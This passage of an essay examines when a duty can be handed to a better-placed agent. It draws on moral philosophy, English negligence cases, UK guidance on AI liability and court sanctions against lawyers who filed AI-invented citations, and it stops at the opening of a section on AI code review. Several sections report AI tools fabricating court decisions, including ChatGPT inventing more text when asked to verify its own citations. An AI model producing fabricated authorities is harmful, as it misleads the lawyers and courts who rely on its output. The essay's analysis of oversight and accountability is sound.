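An official who insisted on reading every letter herself would then be putting her own part in the work ahead of the people the work is for. This seems right when she owes a result, but it fails when she owes the act itself, because the second step is then false. Collins and Lawford-Smith allow for both cases. They think a state can discharge a duty by contracting it out, for example by hiring a private military company to assist it in a just war and keeping its side of the contract. But when Australia owed Aboriginal people an apology for forcibly taking children from their families, an apology from anyone else would not have met that duty.

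The third step is that the firm *would* catch more errors, which is a stronger claim than that it *could*. *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* explains why this matters for duties to help. Several people may be well placed to help someone, each with a good enough chance of succeeding without excessive burden or harm to either side. All of them have a duty to help, but the best-placed person's duty is stronger, because the others might prevent a better outcome. For example, a clumsy swimmer might give a drowning toddler concussion while rescuing him, when a better swimmer was about to rescue him unharmed. The better swimmer's presence weakens the clumsy swimmer's duty to go in but does not remove it.

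In an example from the same paper, Ash has broken his leg, and his housemate Brandy is best placed to take him to hospital but is going to watch television instead. Their neighbour Cara knows this and cannot change Brandy's mind. Brandy still has her duty, because being unwilling to do a duty does not remove it. But Cara now has a strong duty too, since from her point of view Brandy's refusal is a fact of the situation. A firm whose excellent staff are going to skim the letters is like Brandy, and the official who knows this is like Cara.

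A person may delegate a duty to a better-placed agent if the duty is to achieve a result and the agent will actually do the work. She is required to delegate it if, in addition, keeping the work would leave the people who need protection clearly worse off and handing it over would be only a small burden on her. She may not delegate a duty that she has to carry out herself, even to a better-placed agent.

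Even where the argument works, it may not support stepping back completely. If two checkers catch more than one does, as Lockhart thought of the engineers at Boulding, the applicants are best protected when both the official and the firm check, so she should add the firm's work to her own. She should also avoid getting in the firm's way. In the abstract of a talk for the Stockholm philosophy colloquium, Goodin argues that people have no general duty to help others do their duty, but do have a general duty to let them do it, owed mainly to the people the duty serves. On this view, an official who gave the firm the letters too late for it to read them would wrong the applicants more than the firm.

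### Complying with a reason and conforming to it

Someone who uses a better-placed agent may do so for the wrong reasons, or without thinking about the reasons at all. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguishes complying with a reason from conforming to it. As Hass (2017) explains in *The Methods of Normativity*, a person *complies* when she does what a reason requires because of that reason, and merely *conforms* when she does it for some other reason. A man who promised to sell his car to a friend, and does so only because nobody else offered as much, conforms to his promise without complying with it. Hass questions whether mandatory norms require compliance. According to *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Raz himself thinks reasons are generally reasons for conformity.

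This distinction differs from the one between discharging a duty and having it dissolved. If Tui takes all four steps only because she wants a seat on the board, she appears to discharge her duty while merely conforming, since the steps don't concern her motive. If she instead stays at home while the board works, she has not even conformed, because she did nothing.

If conformity is usually enough, the benefits official need not check the letters out of concern for the applicants, and perhaps need not rely on her own judgement to get them right. In a draft of *Reason & Reasons*, Raz observes that automatic processes which bypass our reasoning are often best at making us conform to reasons. This thought extends naturally to hired reviewers, though he is not writing about them.

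Raz's theory of authority limits the case for passing a duty to a more capable group. In *The Problem of Authority*, he gives two conditions for one person to have legitimate authority over another. First, the subject must conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority than by following those reasons directly. Second, conforming to those reasons must matter more than deciding for herself. If we treat the firm's corrections like an authority's directives, its lower error rate satisfies the first condition but does not show that it meets the second. The second condition makes an exception similar to the one for Australia's apology, since in both cases it matters who acts as well as what happens.

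### When the overseer created the risk

Tui has the same general duty to help people in need as her neighbours, since she had nothing to do with the earthquake. An overseer often has a special responsibility from having put a system into use, and that responsibility is harder to discharge in Tui's way.

A special responsibility may not weaken when someone else is better placed to act. *When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* makes its claim only about duties to assist. In *Apportioning responsibilities*, Goodin (1987) gives the example of a mother who neglects her child, who dies. The neighbours could have seen the neglect at close quarters for a long time, while a health visitor, the official who should have been calling to check on infants, would have made only a brief inspection. Goodin still holds the health visitor more responsible than the neighbours, because detecting neglect was the health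 visitor's job. He thinks people get particular jobs largely because of their ability, but once someone has the job, it does not pass to a neighbour who could see more.

The example also bears on a disagreement about where special responsibilities come from. According to *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, the main rival to Goodin's theory holds that people take them on voluntarily, as they do with promises and contracts. On that view, the benefits official would presumably remain responsible until somebody entitled to release her did so. On Goodin's view, she would remain responsible as long as the applicants were vulnerable to her choices, which they are if she can replace the firm or switch off the software.

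Special responsibilities may also require more than trying. Adams holds that a ship's captain, like the building contractor, is responsible for the result and must get the passengers to their destination. Tui only had to do what she could, so she can discharge her duty while the victims remain homeless. If an overseer's duty is like the captain's, she has not discharged it when she takes four careful steps and an error is still missed, although those steps give her a good defense against blame.

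Suppose a landslide caused by Tui's quarrying, rather than an earthquake, ruined the ten villagers. The other eighty-nine still owe the victims help, but Tui owes it to them to repair the harm she caused. If the board rehouses everyone, she no longer has to do it herself, but her neighbours can fairly ask her to pay. If the board does nothing, it is hard to accept that she had already met her duty and has only now acquired a new one.

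Collins and Lawford-Smith treat a state's duties to remedy harm it has caused, like its duties under contracts, as exceptions to their account, because these duties come from the state's own acts and not from duties that citizens passed to it. The exception concerns where a duty comes from, so it doesn't show that Tui could not hire someone to clear the rubble. The four steps don't show that hiring someone would be enough, either.

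### Recipients that are not groups of people

Collins and Lawford-Smith assume that a group can have duties only if it has a shared procedure for making decisions. The village board and the firm both have one. Three colleagues who receive the same email asking someone to look over the letters do not, and each may think one of the others is doing it. An official who wants them to take on the checking has to organise them first, which is part of the first step.

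If the official uses an AI model instead, the first step carries over and may even be easier, because she can compare several models on old letters whose errors she already knows, whereas Tui has to take her neighbours as they are. The second step also carries over, since willing happens in the official's own mind.

The third step applies only in part to the official's case. When Tui told the board what she wanted, she also gave it a duty to the victims. The official's instructions to a model create a new duty only if a model can have one, which is a separate question. If it cannot, she has handed over the work without giving anyone else a duty to the applicants, unless the company that supplies the model has accepted one.

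The hardest step to apply to a model is forming a reasonable belief that it is doing its job. A citizen could sometimes simply trust the state, because a state has duties and it can be reasonable to assume that it is fulfilling them. A model has no duties, so the official cannot reasonably trust it in the same way. She needs other evidence, such as how many errors it catches when she plants some in the letters, and she needs to test it again when the benefit rules change. A model also has no equivalent of Kea, a fellow member with a duty to notice that the bread has not arrived and bake it himself. The official remains responsible for noticing and fixing the model's failures unless she assigns that job to someone else.

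## A school swimming lesson and a foster home in English law

On Collins and Lawford-Smith's account, Tui's duty to the earthquake victims required her only to do what she could. English courts sometimes have to decide whether a public body owed more than that, because an injured person's claim for damages depends on it. Two UK Supreme Court decisions concern councils that relied on outsiders to look after children. Essex County Council hired contractors to teach swimming, and the court held that its duty to the pupils continued after it handed over the lessons. Nottinghamshire County Council placed children with foster parents, and the court held that it had no such duty, but made it pay damages for a different reason.

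### The lesson at Gloucester Park pool

On 5 July 2000, ten-year-old Annie Woodland went with her class to their weekly swimming lesson in Basildon. Essex was responsible for her school. It had a contract with Beryl Stopford, whose business supplied the swimming teacher, Paula Burlinson, and the lifeguard, Deborah Maxwell. Three teachers from the school came to supervise the changing rooms and the poolside. Annie got into difficulty in the water and suffered a serious brain injury from lack of oxygen.

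Burlinson believed Annie had been in the water for about 15 seconds. In the High Court's *Woodland v Maxwell & Anor* (2015), Mr Justice Blake found she had been there for at least 50 seconds and had been taking in water for at least 30. Burlinson was apparently teaching only a few feet away, and Maxwell never climbed into the lifeguard's chair. The judge thought a lifeguard was especially important as an independent observer when the class was so large. Lockhart wanted a second engineer at Boulding for much the same reason, but at the pool both Burlinson and Maxwell failed to notice Annie's distress.

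Before that trial, the courts had to decide whether Annie could sue Essex for the negligence of people it did not employ. The High Court and the Court of Appeal said she could not. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), five UK Supreme Court judges unanimously held that she could. Their decision did not depend on whether Essex had chosen its contractor badly.

### Taking care and seeing that care is taken

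Under the ordinary law of negligence, people are liable for their own carelessness. Someone who hires an independent contractor, meaning a person who runs their own business rather than an employee, must take reasonable care themselves but is not normally liable if the contractor is careless. In the leading judgment in *Woodland*, Lord Sumption contrasted this with a duty to make sure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care, which lawyers call a non-delegable duty. The name is misleading, because a person with this duty can usually delegate the work but remains liable if the other person does it carelessly.

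Suppose Essex had picked an excellent contractor, checked everyone's qualifications and sat in on several lessons, but the lifeguard then stopped watching the pool. Essex would have fulfilled a duty to take care but broken a duty to see that care was taken. Neither duty requires Essex to guarantee a child's safety, so it would have broken neither if a pupil had collapsed from a heart condition that nobody could have detected and everyone at the pool had responded properly. A non-delegable duty is therefore close to a duty to ensure that someone checks well.

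Lord Sumption traced the idea to nineteenth-century disputes between neighbours. In one, from 1883, a builder working on the defendant's house cut into a shared wall, and part of the house next door collapsed. Lord Blackburn held that the defendant could hire a builder and agree with him that the builder would bear the cost of any mishap, but that this did not free the defendant from his own duty to the neighbour. Brandt makes the same argument about Mary's library book.

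In a later case about a coal company's duty to its miners, Lord Macmillan said that a mine owner without technical qualifications *must* leave technical management to someone else. The owner remains responsible, however competent that person is. So even if someone ought to hand over the work because another agent would do it better, it does not follow that they may also hand over the duty.

### Lord Sumption's five conditions

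Non-delegable duties are exceptions in a body of law that normally requires fault, and Lord Sumption wanted to prevent "the exception from eating up the rule". He put aside an older group of cases about unusually dangerous work, which he thought often relied on arbitrary distinctions. For the remaining cases, he gave five conditions, all of which Annie's case met:

1. *The injured person is especially vulnerable, or depends on the defendant for protection.* Patients and children are the main examples, and Annie was a child of ten.
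2. *An earlier relationship puts that person in the defendant's care, and implies a positive duty to protect them.* Annie's school had taken charge of her, and so had to do more than avoid injuring her.
3. *The injured person has no control over how the defendant performs the duty.* Neither Annie nor her parents could choose who taught her to swim.
4. *The defendant has delegated an integral part of that duty, along with its care and control of the person.* Swimming was part of the school's teaching, and the contractors needed authority over the pupils to give the lesson.
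5. *The third party was negligent in doing that very task, and not in some side matter.* Watching the children is an essential part of a swimming lesson, and the trial judge later found that Burlinson and Maxwell had both done it negligently.

The fourth condition excludes many of the services that outsiders provide to schools. If a class visits a zoo and the zoo is careless, the school is not liable, because it has not given the zoo control over the children. Lord Sumption also approved an earlier decision about a taxi firm that drove children to school. The education authority had a statutory duty to arrange and pay for transport, but not to provide it. The authority would have been liable for its own negligence, for instance in choosing the firm, but not for the firm's negligence.

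Courts have also applied the test outside schools. Ashfords' *Woodland the case continues* describes a case in which a court held the Home Office liable for its agent's negligent medical treatment. The agent had given the claimant an anti-malarial drug that caused a severe psychotic reaction.

### The foster homes in Nottinghamshire

In *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a woman whom the council had taken into care in 1985, when she was seven. The council placed her with two foster families at different times. The foster mother in one family abused her physically and emotionally, and the foster father in the other abused her sexually. She did not claim that the council had been careless in choosing or supervising the foster parents.

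The trial judge thought that her case met all five of Lord Sumption's conditions, but he rejected the non-delegable duty because he thought it would unfairly impose the cost on councils and might discourage them from using foster care. The Supreme Court agreed with the result but not with his reasoning. Lord Reed explained that the five conditions were already meant to identify when such a duty was fair, so judges should not routinely add a separate test of fairness. He asked instead whether the council had to provide the child's daily care itself or only arrange and monitor it. He concluded that the council only had to arrange and monitor the care, and gave three main reasons.

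Lord Reed's first reason was the wording of the Child Care Act 1980, which told councils to "discharge" their duty to provide accommodation and maintenance in one of several ways, including placing a child with foster parents. He inferred that the council performed this duty by making the placement, and so did not delegate it to the foster parents. His second reason was that regulations set out in detail how councils had to approve and inspect foster homes. He thought this would have been unnecessary if councils were already responsible for everything that went wrong there.

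The third reason was about families. The Act gave councils the powers and duties of parents. Parents who hire a babysitter must take reasonable care themselves, but they don't guarantee that the babysitter will do the same. Councils could also let a child in care stay with relatives. If a council were liable for whatever the relatives did, it would have a financial reason to refuse, even when staying with them was best for the child.

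The first two reasons seem weak by themselves. The sentence containing the word "discharge" also covers placing a child in a children's home, where the council's own employees may provide the daily care. Detailed rules about inspection could exist to prevent abuse, regardless of who pays damages for it. The argument about families is stronger, but it applies better to grandparents than to foster parents whom the council has recruited and trained. Lord Reed relied on that difference later in his judgment.

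Nottinghamshire did have demanding duties. For placements expected to last more than eight weeks, someone had to inspect the home beforehand. A visitor had to see the child within a month, then at least every one to three months, depending on the circumstances. People other than the usual visitors had to review the child's welfare within three months, then at least every six months. If a visitor thought the child was in danger, the council had to remove the child immediately. These rules resemble Goodin's three requirements, that a responsible person be satisfied with the process, keep checking it, and change it when it stops working. In Lord Reed's view, a council that did all this with reasonable care had fulfilled its duties regarding the child's daily care, even if a foster parent secretly abused the child.

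### Why Nottinghamshire still had to pay

The claimant won her case on a different ground, vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. Employers, for example, are liable for many of the wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employers have not broken any duty of their own.

Foster parents are not employees, but four of the five judges thought the relationship was similar enough to employment. The council recruited and trained them, paid them allowances, and used them to provide its own childcare service. By placing children in private homes, it gave foster parents authority over them where it could not watch closely, which created a risk of abuse. It also controlled much of what happened, including holidays and medical treatment, and it could afford to compensate victims, which most foster parents could not.

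Lord Hughes disagreed. He thought foster parents looked more like carefully chosen independent contractors, and he worried that the same reasoning would make councils liable for parents and other relatives. Lord Reed replied that parents bringing up their own child are not doing the council's work, and the council has not recruited or trained them.

It is consistent to hold that daily care was not the council's duty and that the foster parents were providing it as part of the council's service. Whether an organisation owes someone a task is a separate question from whether the person doing the task is working for it. When a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a pedestrian, the driver's employer has to pay, although it never owed the pedestrian a delivery. Similarly, Nottinghamshire's having to pay does not mean it had broken a duty of its own.

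### Liability without fault

The legal scholar Glanville Williams argued in 1956 that only the person at fault should be liable. If Essex was as careful as anyone could ask, it seems unfair to treat it as a wrongdoer because a lifeguard was not paying attention. Williams also doubted that injured people needed a second defendant to sue, since contractors were often richer than those who hired them.

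Lady Hale, who wrote a separate judgment in *Woodland*, answered that large organisations now often outsource their responsibilities to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. Later events in Annie's case support her. Burlinson had no insurance for the lesson, and in 2014 Stopford's insurer decided that its policy did not cover the claim. Without the claim against Essex, Annie could have recovered damages only from the lifeguard's insurer.

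That argument is about who can pay, and it would apply equally to a rich stranger. Lord Sumption's argument from dependence explains why the school in particular should pay. The law requires parents to send their children to school, where the staff have authority over them. Parents usually know nothing about the contractors a school hires, and only the school can find out whether they are competent. It is reasonable for a body with this much control to answer for how others use that control on its behalf.

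Lady Hale gave the example of three girls injured in careless swimming lessons. Amelia attends a private school, which has a contractual obligation to see that the lessons are safe. Belinda's school employs its own swimming teachers and is vicariously liable for them. Clara's state-funded school uses a contractor, so without a non-delegable duty she could not sue her school, although she depends on it as much as the other two depend on theirs. Before schools began to outsource this work, most children in Clara's position would have had the same protection as Belinda.

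This reply shows why a school should not lose a duty by outsourcing it, but not why the two cases were decided differently. The seven-year-old in foster care depended on the council at least as much as a pupil depends on her school, and she had no more choice about her foster parents than Annie had about the lifeguard. The decisions differ because Essex had undertaken to teach and supervise its pupils, whereas the court held that Nottinghamshire had only to arrange and monitor a child's daily care. Dependence is a reason to make somebody responsible, but the court still had to decide what that responsibility required.

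Essex later tried to recover the whole cost from Maxwell, or at least half. In *Woodland v Maxwell & Ors* (2015), Mr Justice Blake in the High Court ordered her to contribute one third. He thought Burlinson was mainly to blame, and saw no reason to pass all of the council's responsibility to Maxwell just because she was insured. Essex was left with the other two thirds although it had played no part in the lesson, so, like Adams's building contractor, it had to answer for a result that was other people's fault.

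### Diagnostic tools in hospitals

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a Legal Statement on harm caused by AI. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it. The statement gives an expert view of existing law but does not bind courts.

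The main example of a non-delegable duty in Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) is an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer and uses it to treat patients. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by arguing that the developer was at fault. The law firm Mills & Reeve adds that the trust may seek a contribution from the developer, as Essex did from Maxwell.

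The example depends on hospitals having a non-delegable duty to their patients. Mondaq's *Medical Law Briefing December 2021* (2021) points out that the court's remarks about hospitals in *Woodland* were not strictly part of its decision, since the case concerned a school. But appellate judges have made similar remarks since 1942, so a court would probably accept that hospitals have this duty.

According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026), the taskforce also thinks that professionals may be liable for *not* using AI when a competent member of their profession would have. Like the mine owner, a hospital could therefore be obliged to use a better tool and still be responsible for the care its patients receive.

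The fifth condition is harder to apply to AI because it requires a third party to have been negligent, and a model is not a legal person and cannot be negligent. The taskforce's example avoids this difficulty because the hospital blames the developer. But suppose the developer tested the tool thoroughly, the hospital's staff used it properly, and it still missed a tumour that a careful radiologist would have seen. It is not clear that anyone failed to take reasonable care, so on the reasoning in *Woodland* the hospital may not have broken its duty. The patient would have a better claim if a careless radiologist had missed the same tumour. She could argue that it was careless to rely on the tool without a radiologist's check, but a court might disagree if the tool usually did better than radiologists.

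The claimant in *Armes* would also have had a weaker case against a council that relied on software. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable for the harm. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI negligently. But if an organisation's only duty is to arrange for work to be done, and it has a model do the work, neither route to liability in these two cases covers the model's mistakes. Someone harmed by one would have to show that a person was careless, for example in choosing or monitoring the model.

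## Lawyers who sign filings that someone else checked

A lawyer normally has to sign a court filing and answer for what it contains, which makes it easier to identify who was careless than it may be when a model's mistake harms someone in other settings. Courts now apply that duty to lawyers who cite cases without checking that they exist, since generative AI tools sometimes invent court decisions that look genuine. *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) reports that a database of such incidents grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Many involve small firms or people who represented themselves. In some cases, the lawyer who got into trouble had not used AI but had trusted someone else's research.

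### The signature under Rule 11

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most documents that lawyers file in US federal civil cases. In the 1980s, it required at least one lawyer to sign each document in their own name. By signing, the lawyer certified that they had read the document and, after a reasonable inquiry, believed it was well grounded in fact and law. If a document broke the rule, the court had to sanction "the person who signed it", the client or both.

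In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a law firm could be sanctioned for a filing that one of its lawyers signed. Ray LeFlore, a lawyer, had claimed without enough investigation that the defendants forged his client's signature. During the case he formed a partnership with Radovan Pavelic and began signing on its behalf. The trial judge imposed a $100,000 sanction, half of it on the partnership. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that only LeFlore could be sanctioned, not his firm.

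Justice Scalia relied mainly on the wording of Rule 11, which began by requiring an individual's signature, so its reference to the person who signed had to mean that individual. He also explained that the rule was meant to make the signer recognise a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" and understand that the filing was not a "team effort". Lawyers can ordinarily delegate work, and partners are ordinarily liable for one another's authorised acts, but Rule 11 departed from these assumptions. A signer could not leave it to a trusted subordinate or a partner to decide whether a document was sound, because by signing he stated that he had applied his own judgment.

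A nondelegable duty is stricter under Rule 11 than in tort law, because the signer must do part of the checking himself. A lawyer who signs without applying his own judgment breaks the rule even if the colleague he trusted got everything right, whereas Essex would have met its duty if its contractors had taken care.

The rule requires a reasonable inquiry, but the lawyer who signs the filing need not do all of it himself. In *Mata v Avianca*, a 2023 American case about invented citations, the judge wrote that good lawyers properly get help from junior lawyers, law students, contract lawyers and databases. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool as well, but he said that the rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file.

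Justice Marshall, who dissented in *Pavelic*, thought that a lawyer might take more care if his carelessness could cost his firm money too, and that the firm would have a reason to monitor its lawyers. Since a 1993 amendment, Rule 11 has let courts sanction any lawyer, firm or party that violated the rule or is responsible for the violation. A firm must share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, but this does not lighten the signer's own duty.

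### Five false citations in Alabama

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, three lawyers at the firm Butler Snow represented the former head of Alabama's prison system, whom a prisoner was suing. William Cranford drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors, Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. Reeves added citations he had found with ChatGPT but had not looked up. Cranford corrected the grammar and typos in these additions but did not check the citations, because he did not usually check what his supervisors added. He then signed and filed both motions.

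Lunsford, who led the practice group, never read the first motion. He looked mainly at the facts and headings of the second, and approved it about fifteen minutes after receiving it. He saw no need for a detailed review because Reeves had already done one.

The prisoner's side noticed five false citations. Reeves accepted the blame and hoped the court would not punish his colleagues for his error. The judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She held that Cranford was obliged to check the citations before he signed, and that even a spot check would have exposed the false ones. Lunsford had allowed his name to appear in the signature block but had not checked anything himself or asked anyone else to.

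This criticism of Lunsford is milder than *Pavelic*, because it implies that asking someone else to check would have counted in his favour. The judge was troubled by the result as well as by each man's conduct, since the motions had reached her without any lawyer making sure they were true. If Lunsford had told a careful junior to look up every case, he might have escaped a sanction. Cranford would be harder to excuse, because he signed the motions.

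The judge relied on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers because Rule 11 excludes motions about discovery, the process by which each side gets evidence from the other. Using that power requires bad faith or its equivalent, and she found that the three men's indifference to the truth met this standard. She released Butler Snow without a sanction because the firm had warned its lawyers about AI in 2023 and required them to check AI results fully. If the same citations had appeared in a motion unrelated to discovery, Rule 11 would have made the firm jointly responsible unless the circumstances were exceptional, and its policies might not have protected it.

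The errors entered these motions during review. Lunsford explained that in his group, whoever adds an authority is expected to check its accuracy, so he would not have expected Cranford to check a supervisor's additions. This is a reasonable way to divide work, and it seems to have served the group well. After the hearing, 28 lawyers from an outside firm checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications.

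But Lunsford learned this only afterwards. He told the court that in over ten years he had never known Reeves to add a citation without validating it. The judge pointed out that Lunsford had described no way of finding out if Reeves had. In Goodin's terms, Lunsford could not be satisfied that a process was at work, because he had never looked. Butler Snow also argued that real cases supported the same legal points. The judge called this "pure luck" and, like Ellin and Carper, gave no credit for it.

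### A barrister's cases and a client's research

In England, a solicitor usually runs a case and may hire a barrister, a specialist in advocacy, to draft the legal arguments. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court dealt with two cases in which solicitors had relied on someone else's citations.

In the first case, Haringey Law Centre, a charity, represented a man who wanted the local council to house him while it reviewed his application. Victor Amadigwe, the centre's solicitor, instructed Sarah Forey, a barrister who was still in training. She drafted and signed the grounds for the claim, which cited five cases that did not exist. Nobody at the centre checked her citations, and it had not occurred to Amadigwe that a barrister might rely on fake cases. Forey denied using AI tools for her research. The court concluded that either she had included fake cases deliberately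 or her denial was untrue, but it did not settle which.

An earlier judge had ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each, and had said that the solicitors shared responsibility for getting the document right. The High Court of Justice then referred Forey and Amadigwe to their regulators. It identified two matters for Amadigwe's regulator to consider: what he had done to satisfy himself that Forey was competent, and how he responded when the council's solicitor wrote that the cases could not be found. Amadigwe asked Forey for copies, which she never sent. She drafted a reply that treated the false citations as "cosmetic errors", and he told a paralegal to send it after changing "I" to "we".

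Both of these matters fall under a delegator's remaining duty to choose well and step in, and neither was Amadigwe's failure to look up the cases before the claim was filed. Yet the court also stated in the same judgment that lawyers who rely on other people's AI-assisted research have a duty to check it. Perhaps the two positions can be reconciled, because Amadigwe had no particular reason to suspect a barrister's citations until the council's first letter gave him a very good one. The court found no fault with the paralegal, who had referred everything to her supervisor or to Forey and done as she was told.

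The second case was stranger because the client did the legal research. Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and another company. He used AI tools and other online sources, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on the research in his own witness statement. Of the 45 citations put to the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One of these was attributed to the judge who was dealing with the application.

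Al-Haroun accepted responsibility and tried to absolve his lawyer, Hussain, but the court referred Hussain and his firm to the regulator anyway. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research, "rather than the other way around". Hussain could not have argued in his defence that he chose the best person for the job, because his client was worse placed to do it than he was.

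A barrister had also read the documents in the second case. He advised against making the application, but apparently did not mention that any of the cited cases were fake. The court decided not to refer him to his regulator, partly because his precise advice was in dispute, but also because he had not put the material before the court. So the court enforced a duty on the lawyer who presented the material, not on everyone who could have noticed that it was false.

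### What lawyers may hand to others

Professional rules allow lawyers to delegate a lot of work, but under the code of conduct for solicitors in England and Wales, a solicitor "remains accountable" for work that others carry out for them. The High Court of Justice treated AI in the same way, comparing a lawyer who uses AI research to one who relies on a trainee or an internet search. It said lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as official databases of legislation and judgments, before using it.

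The comparison with a trainee is right about who is accountable, but it may understate how much checking AI requires. A trainee who claims to have read a case can explain where she found it, and could lose her career if she made it up. When the court in *Mata* asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyer used ChatGPT to check its own citations by asking it to summarise the cases, and it produced more invented text.

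Supervision is a duty in its own right. Barristers who supervise trainees must have appropriate training, provide a suitable programme and keep evidence of the trainee's progress. Forey said nobody had checked her written work. Her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision, and the court asked the regulator to look into it. The court also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure their lawyers comply, and warned that judges may ask whether those measures were taken. In a later decision on immigration cases, the Upper Tribunal held that lawyers who fail to supervise colleagues they are responsible for do not discharge their duty to the tribunal.

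In Alabama, the problem was that a junior lawyer had deferred to a senior one. Butler Snow told the court that it would require a review of every legal authority before filing. The firm also needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify what they sign, even when a senior lawyer sent it. This may be hard to enforce, because junior lawyers would have to check the work of the people who assess them.

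Clients also delegate, usually to someone who knows far more law than they do. *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes a case in which a New York federal judge entered a default judgment against a company in February 2026 because its lawyer had repeatedly filed unchecked AI text with false citations. The company could presumably sue the lawyer for malpractice, but this would only shift the cost of the failure to him. It is hard to say what the company should have done differently, unless it knew that the judge had already threatened him with sanctions.

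### A second review that also failed

In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American law firm, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained material invented by AI. Opposing lawyers had found the errors. According to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026), the firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules on AI, and its manual included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm admitted that its lawyers had not followed these policies. Its general citation review also missed the AI errors, along with others that seem to have come at least partly from human mistakes. The firm had to make roughly 40 corrections to the motion and related documents.

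The reviewers missed routine errors as well as the invented cases, which suggests that the review was not working properly for any kind of error. If they had missed only the invented cases, the explanation might have been that AI errors are unusually convincing. Above the Law suggests that lawyers edit more lightly as AI does more of the drafting, which is plausible, but the article offers no direct evidence that it happened here.

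The same article recommends that a junior lawyer check every line of a filing by hand and that a more senior lawyer then do the same. The second check would help only if the senior lawyer works as though the first had not been done. Lunsford looked less carefully because Reeves had already reviewed the motion. A second reviewer who relies on the first offers little of the protection that Lockhart expected from a second engineer.

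The partner who wrote the letter apologised "on behalf of our entire team", the news site PYMNTS reported. Justice Scalia might have objected that a filing is not a team's responsibility. But a firm can arrange reviews that an individual signer often cannot. Sullivan & Cromwell reviewed all its other filings in the case, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026), and Butler Snow paid for a review that covered 40 cases. This is a good reason to hold firms answerable as well, as Rule 11 now does.

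### If a tool checks citations better than the lawyer

Suppose a tool compares every citation with an official database. Out of 1,000 invented citations, it misses one, while a tired lawyer misses 20. A court that wanted only to keep invented cases out of its files should prefer the tool. If the tool and the lawyer made their mistakes independently, using both would let through about one invented citation in 50,000. In practice the benefit would probably be smaller, because a lawyer who knows the tool has approved a citation is likely to check it less closely.

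Yet the tool would solve only part of the problem. It would catch invented citations, but it would not make lawyers read the genuine cases they cite. It would also remove a sign of this failure, since an invented citation is strong evidence that the lawyers who filed it never read the case they were relying on. One of the false citations in Alabama used the name of a real case, but that case was about a criminal sentence, not discovery. In a British tax appeal that the High Court of Justice describes, a man used AI to prepare his arguments and cited genuine cases that did not support them.

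A better tool might catch these errors too, by comparing each case with the claim it is supposed to support. If it did this more reliably than lawyers, accuracy would no longer be a reason to make them check in person. *Pavelic* offers another reason, that a lawyer who expects to bear the whole sanction will take more care. But courts could punish a lawyer for choosing or testing the tool badly without requiring her to repeat its work. The threat of a sanction therefore supports making someone liable, but does not show that the same person must do the checking.

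Justice Marshall's dissent contains a better argument for a personal duty. He observed that the signature identifies one person who can answer the court's questions about a document, perhaps months or years after filing. The signer gives the court their word that the document is sound and is ready to explain why. When the council first asked Haringey Law Centre for the five cases on 4 February, the centre could only pass the question to Forey. It did not realise that the cases were fake until the hearing on 3 April. A solicitor who had tried to read them could have answered almost at once.

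Vouching also explains why the duty can fall on people who are not the best checkers. In *Business Guides* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a client who signs a document also has a personal, nondelegable responsibility, even if represented by a lawyer. The client may know little law, which suggests that a signature provides more than expertise. The argument is not conclusive, because clients often know the facts better than anyone else.

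But a named lawyer can vouch for a document only if they know what is in it. Cranford mistakenly added Lynette Potter, a lawyer who had played no part in preparing the second Alabama motion, to its signature block. Daniel Chism's name was on the first motion, although he had only been copied on emails about it. Neither could have told the judge anything about the citations, and she released them both. Butler Snow had no policy on whose names should appear in a signature block.

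To vouch for a filing, a lawyer must read it, understand its argument and know the main cases well enough to answer questions about them. She does not have to confirm every page number herself if she has good evidence that a tool does this better. Courts could change the Rule 11 certificate to state this explicitly. Until they do, a lawyer who signs without applying her own judgment makes a false statement, as Dan would if he signed for installations he had not supervised. If she has done her part and a well-tested tool still misses an invented case, she may not deserve a sanction, but like Adams's contractor, she would still owe an explanation and a prompt correction.

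## A software firm where AI models review AI-written code

Code review is the closest thing most software companies have to a lawyer's signature. A programmer who wants to change a program submits a set of proposed edits, called a pull request, and a colleague checks it for faults before it goes into the product. The colleague also learns how the code works. But no rule like Rule 11 requires the reviewer to be a person, and AI models now review a great deal of code, including code that other models wrote. If a reviewer misses a serious fault, it often harms customers, who don't know who or what checked the code.

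### Twice the output, with less human review

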